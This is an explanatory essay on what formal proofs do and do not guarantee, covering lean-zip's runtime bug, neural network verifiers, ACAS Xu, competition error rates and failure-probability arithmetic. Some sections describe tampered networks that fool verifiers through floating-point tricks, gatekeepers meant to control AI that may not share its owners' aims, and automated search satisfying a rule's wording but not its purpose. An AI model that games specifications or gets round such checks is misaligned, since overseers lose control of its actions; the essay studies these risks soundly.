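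### A bug beneath a program proved correct

A case from April 2026 shows the same pattern in code that AI wrote. Ten AI agents had produced lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, along with proofs in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. One of the main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(data)) = data$$

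*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a researcher had another AI agent attack the program. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not see claims that the code was correct and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that try huge numbers of unusual inputs, for about 19 hours and found two bugs in 105,823,818 runs.

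The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes of memory, but it calculates the total with 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero at $2^{64}$. For the largest possible $n$, this gives:

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes but lets the program write far more. The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which used the size stated in a file's header without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash.

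Neither bug contradicts the theorem. Every Lean proof assumes that the runtime is correct, and nobody had written proofs for the archive reader. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas an attacker would supply a file made some other way. A program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem's equation, so a claim that lean-zip compresses correctly needs support from its other proofs and its tests.

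The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, a strong result for a type of program with a long history of them. The blog post's title could give the opposite impression. By contrast, a slide that Lean (2026) published in June still reported that an AI had "proved the code correct", next to a version of the theorem. Users must also place some trust in Lean's proof checker. In July, its developers fixed a flaw that a malicious program could have used to make it accept a false theorem.

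AI is also making it practical to move the boundary between the verified and unverified parts of a system. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports proofs about the machine code of Signal's main software library, including the secrecy of its handshake, the exchange that sets up a conversation. Because the proofs start from the machine code, they do not depend on the compiler. Lean checks the approximately 6.5 million lines of proof that AI agents wrote, so nobody needs to read them, but people do need to examine the roughly 26,000 lines the proofs rely on, which describe how the processor behaves and what the software should guarantee.

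## Proofs about neural networks and AI systems

The proofs about Signal's library start from a written description of what the software should do. Most neural networks have no such description, because they learn their behaviour from examples. A network is still an exact mathematical function, so researchers can prove things about it, but usually only about a small part of its behaviour. Some researchers want to go much further and require proofs that advanced AI is safe.

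### What a network verifier proves

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. A network verifier is a program that tries to prove statements of this form:

$$\forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in Y$$

Here $f$ is the network, $X$ is a set of inputs and $Y$ is a set of acceptable outputs.

Many networks are built from a simple unit called a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Take an invented network with one input $x$, two such units, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$, and the output $y = h_1 + h_2$. To prove that $y$ is at most 2 whenever $x$ is between −1 and 2, a verifier can proceed as follows:

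1. Carry the range of inputs through the network. $h_1$ is between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ is between 0 and 1, so $y$ is between 0 and 3. This is too loose to settle the question, because it allows both units to be large at once.
2. Split the problem in two. If $x$ is at least 0, then $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ equals $x$, which is at most 2.
3. If $x$ is below 0, then $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ equals $-x$, which is at most 1.

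Both cases meet the limit, which proves the statement. The best current tools work in much the same way, but they use better bounds and run many cases at once on graphics processors. The difficulty is the number of splits, because a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of cases. No known method is fast on every network.

### One property of the ACAS Xu networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied a verifier to a realistic problem, ACAS Xu, which has been the standard test case ever since. ACAS Xu is the drone version of ACAS X and can direct an aircraft to turn as well as to climb or descend. The early prototype chose its turns from a table of scores of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 MB.

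Each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) has its own network. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

In words, the third of the ten properties that the researchers checked is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In numbers, the set $X$ is:

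| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 ft |
| Direction of the intruder | Within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | At least 3.10 radians (178°), so almost exactly opposite |
| Ownship's speed | At least 980 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 ft/s |

$Y$ is the set of outputs in which some other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict". The property was meant for 42 networks, and Reluplex proved it for all of them in about eight hours of computing.

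The theorem's numerical bounds cover far fewer encounters than its verbal description does. Aircraft closing at 1,940 ft/s cover 1,800 ft in 0.93 seconds. Even if the ownship instantly began a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, it would move only about 22 ft sideways before the aircraft met. If both were at the same altitude, there would be a near mid-air collision whatever the network advised. The theorem is a useful check, since a network that failed it would be badly wrong, but it barely supports a claim that the networks prevent collisions.

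Two of the failed proofs were also informative. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. The fault there was in the specification. For another property, the verifier found an input on which a network was inconsistent with the table, and the plan was to retrain the network.

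### What the property leaves out

A network that copied the table perfectly would also copy its mistakes, and nobody has proved that the table's advice is safe. The property also covers only one advisory from one network at one instant. In flight, the system operates in a closed loop, where each advisory changes the aircraft's path, which changes the next inputs and can change which network gives the next advisory.

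*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) checked the closed loop and got a very different result, finding the system unsafe. In one run, an intruder approaches from behind. Over 11 seconds, the system switches between four networks and advises a weak right turn and then a strong one, while the distance between the aircraft shrinks from about 4,200 ft to 1,800 ft. Separate proofs about each of the four networks would not show how they behave in sequence.

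*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) combines a proof about motion with a check of the network, which avoids simulating the flight step by step. It applies this method to networks that give vertical advisories. For level flight, it lists six cases, each with a different previous advisory, in which the network is unsafe. Earlier researchers had proved a network of this kind correct in some special cases and incorrect in others, so "verified" and "unsafe" could both accurately describe the same design.

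Another gap is that no property covers errors in measuring the distances, angles and speeds, which the networks receive as exact numbers. The 45 networks also come from an early prototype, not the system that aircraft carry. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes two newer open-source sets as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes. A developer whose tool "verifies ACAS Xu" has normally run it on those 45 networks and the ten properties from 2017.

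### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers reason about a network that uses real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, for example:

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0$$

The sum in the brackets needs one more digit than the format can hold, so the computer rounds the 1 away. In the 64-bit format, the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters, because subtracting $2^{24}$ before adding the 1 gives the right answer in both formats. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

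Floating-point errors are usually tiny, but they can change a network's answer when two scores are nearly equal. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used these errors to construct images that violate a network's verified guarantee.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attacker can make the difference as large as they want. Suppose a network calculates the expression above and uses the result as a switch. With real numbers, the switch is always 1 and the network behaves well. On a 32-bit computer, the switch is 0 and the network can do something else. A verifier that assumes real numbers will correctly prove the good behaviour but miss the bad behaviour. The researchers built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations, and fooled every verifier they tested.

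This attack requires tampering with the network, so it matters most when a developer obtains a network from elsewhere. For an honestly trained network, the concern is inputs close to a boundary between two answers. Szász and colleagues point out that verifying the network in exact arithmetic would not help, since the deployed network would still use floating point. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as a more promising route because its rounding errors have a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is one attempt to address the floating-point problem directly. Until such methods are common, a safety case should identify the number format and hardware that a network proof covers.

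### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they sometimes give wrong answers. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs them on the same problems and compares the results. If one verifier reports a proof and another finds an input that breaks the property, the proof must be wrong. But a false proof can go unnoticed if no verifier finds such an input.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests neural network verifiers on networks that contain deliberately hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which has won the last two competitions.

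*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same input could break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. The organisers therefore scored the tools twice, first accepting only counterexamples that broke the property exactly, then allowing a margin of one in a million. The number of wrong answers rose from 62 in the first count to 495 in the second. Most came from SobolBox, a sampling-based tool whose developer calls its proofs unsound, but the total for the other tools also rose, from 7 to 58.

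Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain why the margin is a problem: it changes the question, so a correct proof can appear to be wrong. Under the 2026 rules, only an exact counterexample, run on fixed reference software, can overturn a proof. The main results were:

| Tool | Problems solved (of 3,373) | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
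|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | None listed |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | None listed |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column counts both false proofs and counterexamples that did not work. Agate's developer blames much of its poor result on a last-minute bug that produced faulty counterexamples. The two competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, but it had 5 errors in 2025 and 94 in 2026, when the problems and rules were different. How reassuring a low error count is therefore depends on the problems used in the test. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, as theorem provers already do.

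### How large a network can be

The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million. The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a tool can prove. The problems set for VGG-16 range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, and a proof is usually much harder when it must cover a larger set of changes.

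Small networks can still be difficult. One set of problems in the competition uses image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. When their proposer ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image, it failed to reach an answer for 2,994 of 60,000 images. The proofs that did succeed show how much accuracy the guarantee costs:

| Largest change to each colour value (scale 0 to 255) | Images classified correctly | Images also proved robust |
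|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

These results cover one type of network on a standard collection of small photographs. A change of 8 on this scale is hard for a person to see.

### Robustness and recognising pedestrians

"Robust" has a narrow meaning in these results. An image classifier is locally robust at a given image $x^*$ if it gives the same label to every image close to it:

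$$\|x - x^*\|_\infty \leq \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(x) = \text{label}(x^*)$$

The left side means that no colour value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. A network that labels a photograph of a pedestrian, and every nearby image, as a lamp post is robust at that photograph. Even when the label is right, the theorem covers only that photograph and its near-copies. It does not apply to a photograph of the same person a step further on or wearing a different coat.

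The competition has a problem set for object detection, which is closer to what a car needs. A simplified version of the detector YOLO passes if, under every allowed change to a given image, at least one of its boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. This test also starts from a particular image. In the traffic-sign problems, the proposers chose three photographs for each network.

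Other problems use changes that could happen in the world. MetaRoom, for example, moves the camera instead of altering pixels, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 25 m/s covers in 0.4 millionths of a second.

A proof that a network detects pedestrians would need a set $X$ containing every image of a pedestrian that the camera could record. Nobody can define this set formally, because a pedestrian may be a child in a costume, a person pushing a bicycle, or someone mostly hidden behind a van. A program that could decide exactly which images belong in $X$ would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

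Researchers can replace the missing definition with a second network. In one problem set, a generator produces camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the property to prove is that another network estimates that distance correctly. A proof covers every image the generator can make within the chosen limits. It covers real roads only if the generator can produce everything a real camera would see, an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

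### The programme for AI with guarantees

Some researchers see proof as the way to control AI systems far more capable than today's. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that it is the only path to controllable general AI. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
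- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Britain's research agency ARIA launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea, with Dalrymple as its first director.

In the terms used for aircraft and cars, the verifier proves $\hat{G}$. The world model is part of $m$, and the claim that it describes the real world well enough belongs to $A$. The framework makes this division explicit, which is a strength because a safety case that used it would have to present the world model as something for reviewers to question.

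Omohundro proposes placing a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and anything it could affect. He does not propose verifying a large network itself, which he agrees is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The AI system would submit a proposed action together with a proof that the action meets the specification. Checking the proof is quick and simple, and the gatekeeper would block the action if the check failed. This resembles a shield, except that the untrusted system has to supply the proof.

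### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers claim too much, although he likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods. His first objection is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools to analyse usefully. The competition results support him, since the largest network there is more than ten times smaller and the properties are mostly about small changes to one input. This objection does not apply to a gatekeeper, which never analyses the network. He also warns against treating floating-point numbers as real numbers, and the attacks by Szász and colleagues confirm the problem.

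His second objection to the three-part framework is that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather people spent the effort on asking directly what could go wrong. He is right that the difficulty ends up there, but moving a problem can make it easier. Koopman and colleagues moved all the uncertainty about a car's braking into whether the car had correctly identified the road conditions, which engineers can measure. The world model for a general-purpose AI system would have to cover human behaviour, markets and biology, and nobody knows how to measure whether such a model is good enough.

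Hatfield-Dodds criticises Tegmark and Omohundro for proposing that DNA synthesis machines should verify that the DNA they make is safe for people, which he thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that they meant something simpler: a safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This narrower goal is realistic, but the theorem would prove only that the machine makes no unlisted sequences, and the safety of the DNA would depend on the board.

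Andrew Dickson raised similar concerns in 2024. He argued that proofs about AI in the physical world could at best cover rough approximations over short periods, and that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete laws for everyday conditions, and that engineers already have reliable simplified models built on them.

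The first half of this reply does not help much, because the laws of physics alone are not enough to predict how slippery the next bend is. Engineers measure the grip of a tyre on ice rather than calculate it from particle physics. The second half is stronger, because engineers choose designs that they can analyse and so need a model only of the systems they decide to build. Bridges designed by standard rules stay up for decades, and a proof that a bridge obeys those rules would be worth having.

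One critic answered that bridge rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could probably satisfy every rule and still build in a fatal weakness. This is a serious problem for the programme because a gatekeeper is meant to handle an AI system that may not share its owners' aims. Omohundro accepts that today's engineering rules would probably not withstand such an opponent. He wants proofs that hold against every attacker in a stated class, so the definition of that class is another assumption to defend.

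Another critic distinguished between protecting a program and protecting everything else from it. Proving that a program resists attack requires a model of the program. To prove that its harmless-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, one would also need an exact model of that database, including the bug.

Omohundro argues against the sceptics that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find its weaknesses. There is good evidence for this when software is under attack. Testers broke into all four vehicles before DARPA's researchers rebuilt them with verified parts. The argument is less convincing for accidents without an attacker, where systems such as TCAS have prevented collisions without a proof of safety.

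He adds that if a system is safe, a proof must exist, by Gödel's completeness theorem. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that follow logically from the chosen axioms. A robot may be safe because its warehouse floor is always dry. If the axioms do not mention the floor, there may be no proof that the robot is safe. Adding the axiom "the floor is dry" can make a proof possible, but the proof applies to the real robot only if someone keeps the floor dry.

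Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is to a proposed strategy of using AI only to write verified tools, instead of building general-purpose agents. He expects machine learning to outperform hand-specified software at many tasks, so competitors would keep using it. He also notes that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro responds by proposing gatekeepers around computing hardware and other infrastructure. This could work, but only where gatekeepers control every route to something dangerous.

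### When proofs become cheap

The most common practical complaint about formal methods has been that proofs take too long to write. Cohn's work on VIPER stopped partly because no one had built a library of theorems about strings of bits. This complaint is becoming less valid as AI gets better at proving theorems. Omohundro, citing several experts, expected AI to match people with doctorates at this task by 2026, and AI systems have since produced machine-checked proofs that solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

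They can also build the tools. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe used the coding assistant Claude Code to create Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving only 56 fewer problems than the winner, whose developers have worked on it for years.

When proofs take less work to produce, reviewers will reasonably be able to ask for more. Developers could redo a proof after every update instead of citing one for an old version. They could cover the connecting code that earlier projects left out because it was tedious to verify. They could use proof tools to debug a specification by searching for bad behaviour that it allows. The ACAS Xu property that failed on 35 networks shows how quickly a failed proof can reveal a badly chosen requirement.

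Even when proofs become easier to produce, people have to check much the same things by other means. As with *AlphaProof Code*, they still have to read the definitions and requirements behind a proof. They also have to measure the road surface and check that a generator's images resemble what cameras see.

Making proofs easier to produce may even make it more important to get specifications right. If an AI system searches for any plan that provably meets a rule, it may find one that satisfies the rule's wording but not its purpose, like a thrust-reverser controller that never enables the reversers. A human engineer would seldom submit that design, but an automated search could return it unless the specification rules it out.

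### Products that promise proof

Amazon Web Services offers a feature called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. Amazon promised "up to 99% verification accuracy" when it released the feature in August 2025. A valid proof has no error rate, so the figure must describe the process around the proof.

In that process, a language model first translates the company's document into logical rules, and later translates each answer into logic as well. A solver then checks the answer against the rules. If a shop accepts returns "within 30 days", meaning 30 days from delivery, but the translated rule counts from the order date, the solver can then prove that a customer who is entitled to a refund should not get one.

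Amazon's documentation is more careful than the headline. It tells customers to review and test the translated rules. It also warns that the checks do not protect against prompt injection, in which hidden text manipulates a chatbot, and that they ignore any part of an answer the rules do not cover. A safety case could fairly claim that the translated answer agrees with the translated rules, but it would need test results to show how often both translations are right.

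Saying that a network was "verified with PyRAT" or "verified with NNV" is incomplete without the settings used for the run. In 2025 the developers of PyRAT, a closed-source verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, wrote that it maintained floating-point soundness, meaning that rounding could not make its proofs wrong. Their 2026 description limits this claim to CPUs, and PyRAT ran that year on a machine with a GPU, which it can use for larger networks. Two other verifiers, NNV and n2v, can switch to a statistical method whose guarantees are only probabilistic.

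## How much a proof can lower a failure probability

Safety targets are often maximum failure rates. In commercial aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours ($10^{-9}$ per hour). A theorem doesn't give a failure rate, so a safety case needs a calculation that connects the theorem to the target. Even when the proof is flawless, that calculation can show a smaller reduction in the failure rate than hoped.

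Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains where the aviation figure of $10^{-9}$ per hour comes from. If 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they fly about $10^7$ hours. Suppose each of ten subsystems has ten ways to fail catastrophically. If each of these 100 failures has a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the expected number of catastrophes over the life of the fleet is about one.

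### From a theorem to a rate

Let $q$ be the fraction of operating hours in which at least one of the proof's assumptions is false. Let $\lambda_{\text{hold}}$ be the accident rate while all the assumptions hold, and $\lambda_{\text{break}}$ the rate in the remaining hours. By the law of total probability, the overall rate is:

$$\lambda = (1-q)\,\lambda_{\text{hold}} + q\,\lambda_{\text{break}}$$

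In the best case, the proof rules out every accident while its assumptions hold, so $\lambda_{\text{hold}}$ is 0. If the assumptions fail in 1 hour in 10,000, and 1 in 100 of those hours brings an accident, then:

$$\lambda = 0 + 10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

This is a thousand times the aviation target, although the system never has an accident under the conditions of the proof.

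How much the proof lowered the accident rate depends on how safe the unproved design was. If that design had 1 accident in 100,000 hours while the assumptions held, its overall rate was $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, and the proof cut it by a factor of 11. If it had only 1 accident in 10 million such hours, its overall rate was $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, and the proof cut it by just 9%. In both cases the remaining rate is $10^{-6}$, and further proof of the same property would not lower it. To reach $10^{-9}$, the engineers would have to make the assumptions fail a thousand times less often, make such failures a thousand times less dangerous, or combine smaller improvements in both. Koopman and colleagues' limit on collisions between cars is a cautious version of this formula, in which every departure from the assumed road conditions counts as a crash.

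The fraction $q$ makes sense for an assumption that is true in some hours and false in others, such as that the road is dry or that the wheel switch works. Other premises, such as that the specification expresses what the engineers meant, are true or false for the whole life of the system. An assessor can't measure a fraction of hours for these and has to judge how likely they are to be true.

### Why testing cannot confirm the rate

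Measuring the overall rate directly would avoid these judgements, but it takes far too long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. On average, such a system fails once in $10^{10}$ hours. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure:

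| Copies under test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate. Rushby puts the practical limit of this kind of testing at about $10^{-4}$, and only if the test cases occur as often as they would in real use.

Redundant software does not solve the problem. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, the system takes a majority vote, and each version fails $10^{-4}$ times per hour. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ times per hour. But if the true rate of joint failures were $10^{-5}$ per hour, a year of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing none. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that multiple versions failed on the same input much more often than they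 would have if their failures were independent.

Butler and Finelli conclude that anyone choosing between redundant software and formal verification for such systems must rely on "extrapolation or nonexperimental reasoning". Advocates of formal verification are therefore in the same position as advocates of redundancy, because no feasible experiment could show that verified programs reach a failure probability of $10^{-9}$.

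### Software that may be perfect

In 2000, Bev Littlewood of City University in London proposed a different kind of claim, that software is "possibly perfect". Perfect software never fails, however long people use it, whereas correct software only has to match its specification, which may be wrong. The probability of imperfection is an assessor's probability that the software could ever fail in use. Rushby suggests thinking of it as the share of programs with a fault among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same job by the same methods.

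A demand is an occasion on which the software has to act. For a randomly chosen demand, total probability gives:

$$P(\text{fails}) = P(\text{fails} \mid \text{perfect})\,P(\text{perfect}) + P(\text{fails} \mid \text{imperfect})\,P(\text{imperfect})$$

The first term is zero, because perfect software does not fail. In the second, the chance that imperfect software fails on this demand is at most 1. Therefore:

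$$P(\text{fails}) \leq P(\text{imperfect})$$

The same limit applies to the chance that the software *ever* fails, so it is stronger than an ordinary failure rate of the same size. Software that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 demands. But if software has a 1 in 10,000 probability of imperfection, its chance of ever failing is at most 0.01%, however many demands there are.

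In the aircraft example, a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour gives each type of catastrophe about a 1% chance of occurring during the fleet's life. A 1% probability that the program is imperfect would keep that chance equally low. But the expected number of accidents could be much higher in the second case, because an imperfect program could fail repeatedly.

### Rushby's three remaining doubts

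To put a number on imperfection, Rushby considered much the same weaknesses of formal verification as Fetzer had. He ranked three concerns, starting with the most serious:

| Concern | Example | Way to reduce it | Suggested probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formalisation is wrong | libcrux's specification of ML-KEM added the wrong number | Try to prove statements that ought to follow, and check that others fail | $10^{-4}$ |
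| The formalisation or analysis is incomplete | VIPER's proof and simulations used different versions of the block model | Test the finished program on its real platform | "a similar figure" |
| The proof tool accepts a false theorem | A verifier "proves" a property that some input breaks | Use a small trusted core or an independent checker | $10^{-5}$ |

Adding the probabilities gives an upper limit, whether or not the concerns are related:

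$$10^{-4} + 10^{-4} + 10^{-5} = 2.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

Rushby budgeted $10^{-4}$ for all three together, but his figures add up to about twice that. He gives only orders of magnitude, and a factor of two hardly matters at that precision. However, a safety case should not cite him as showing that the total is $10^{-4}$. To stay within the budget, each of the two larger figures would have to be about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$.

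Rushby's decision to leave out wrong requirements matters more. He thinks they are the main source of failures in safety-critical systems, but excludes them because such an error would undermine the whole safety case, not just the proof. But software is perfect only if its requirements are right, so the assessor has to add a figure for doubts about the requirements to the $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ to get a complete probability of imperfection.

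The ranking comes from Rushby's own experience with theorem provers. Others had found flaws in some of his specifications, but none invalidated a theorem. He also knew of no false theorem from a major verification system that had come into wider use. Tool errors should rank higher for neural network verifiers. Even Vibecheck's clean record on more than 3,000 competition problems is compatible with an error rate of nearly 1 in 1,000.

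### A verified monitor beside a complex channel

A probability of imperfection of $10^{-4}$ is too large for many systems on its own, but it is much more useful when the verified software backs up another system. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, took the idea from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a believable claim of perfection, and its required probability of failure was at most $10^{-3}$ per demand. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that its design might have no faults.

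Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail. If one assumes pessimistically that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, then:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \leq P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

The multiplication is valid because B either has a fault or does not, and this is the same on every demand. For someone who already knows $p_A$ and $p_B$, seeing A fail on one demand gives no further information about whether B has a fault.

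Two ordinary failure rates do not multiply in this way. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on 10% of the hard demands and none of the others. Each channel then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 1,000,000. But even if the channels fail independently within the hard demands, both fail on $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1 in 10,000. This is 100 times the product of the two rates, because both channels fail only on the hard demands.

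The product $p_A \times p_B$ is an expectation that accounts for uncertainty about whether B is perfect. The installed B will cover every failure of A if it is perfect, but might cover none of them if it has a fault.

Doubts that affect both channels also spoil the simple product. Both may depend on the same sensor, or their designers may have misunderstood the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby collect such doubts into one probability, $C$, and assume that the system always fails when one of them proves justified:

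$$P(\text{system fails}) \leq C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B$$

British assessors commonly reject any failure probability below about $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ for a whole system. In line with these limits, Littlewood and Rushby suggest $10^{-5}$ for $C$, along with $10^{-3}$ for $p_A$ and $10^{-2}$ for $p_B$, which gives a total of about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. If better testing and proof brought $p_A$ and $p_B$ down to $10^{-4}$ each, their product would fall by a factor of 1,000, but the total would only halve.

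An autonomous vehicle usually needs a monitor that checks the main software continuously, rather than a backup that acts only on demand. The failure rate of the main software then replaces $p_A$, and the rate of failures in shared mechanisms replaces $C$. If the main software fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the product is $10^{-8}$ per hour. If both use a camera that gives them misleading data once in a million hours, the limit rises to about $10^{-6}$ per hour.

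A monitor can also fail to help because its designers chose the wrong condition for it to check. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device checked for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. One still counted as healthy, even though its commands were not reaching the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed, which could have revealed the problem much earlier.

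The probability of a false alarm needs a separate calculation, because the main channel cannot cancel a false alarm. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled and began to roll at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor was designed to treat this rate as impossible, so it flagged a faulty data connection and triggered a reset. The reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. A proof that the monitor's code met its requirements would not have prevented this, because the code did meet them.

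### How often careful arguments are wrong

Philosophers at Oxford used the same decomposition for scientific arguments that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered both a sound argument and a flawed one. Let $s$ be the probability that the argument is sound, $r_{\text{sound}}$ the risk of catastrophe if it is, and $r_{\text{flawed}}$ the risk if it is not. Then:

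$$\text{overall risk} = s\,r_{\text{sound}} + (1-s)\,r_{\text{flawed}}$$

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only $r_{\text{sound}}$. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, as in the example with the broken assumptions.

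To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of biomedical papers. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 papers, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The researchers regard retractions as a lower limit on serious errors.

They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York, which put the risk of destroying the Earth below $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per year. The argument had around 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. Researchers found a flaw in it only after the collider had been running for five years. The corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that the machine is dangerous.

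Ord and colleagues reject the objection that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower a risk estimate as raise it, because when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. They accept a second objection, that every new argument might be flawed too, but point out that two independent arguments are less likely to both be wrong. The same reasoning supports testing verified software, since a test of the real machine can expose a false assumption that no one noticed in the proof.

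Retraction rates are a poor guide to the reliability of a machine-checked proof. Ord and colleagues divide errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. A proof checker removes nearly all errors of calculation, but it does much less to prevent errors caused by a model that leaves something out.

### The evidence for one in 10,000

One objection to figures like Rushby's $10^{-4}$ is that they have no empirical support. Littlewood and Rushby concede that "there is no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection". Showing from the record, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 verified programs are imperfect would require about 30,000 comparable programs, all free of faults after long use. The actual record is short and mixed, with good results for seL4 but errors in HACL*'s specifications and bugs in verified distributed systems. These programs are all larger than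 the simple safety monitor Rushby's figure describes, so they neither support nor refute it.

Littlewood and Rushby reply that the numbers represent an assessor's beliefs, and that writing them down exposes each step to criticism. They add that aviation software developed to the strictest standards has a good safety record, and that their two-channel example needs only 1 in 100 for the verified channel, a value they chose to be very cautious. This last reply is the most convincing, because about 300 fault-free programs would be enough to support that figure. Rushby was unsure whether assessors could credibly claim $10^{-6}$ or less.

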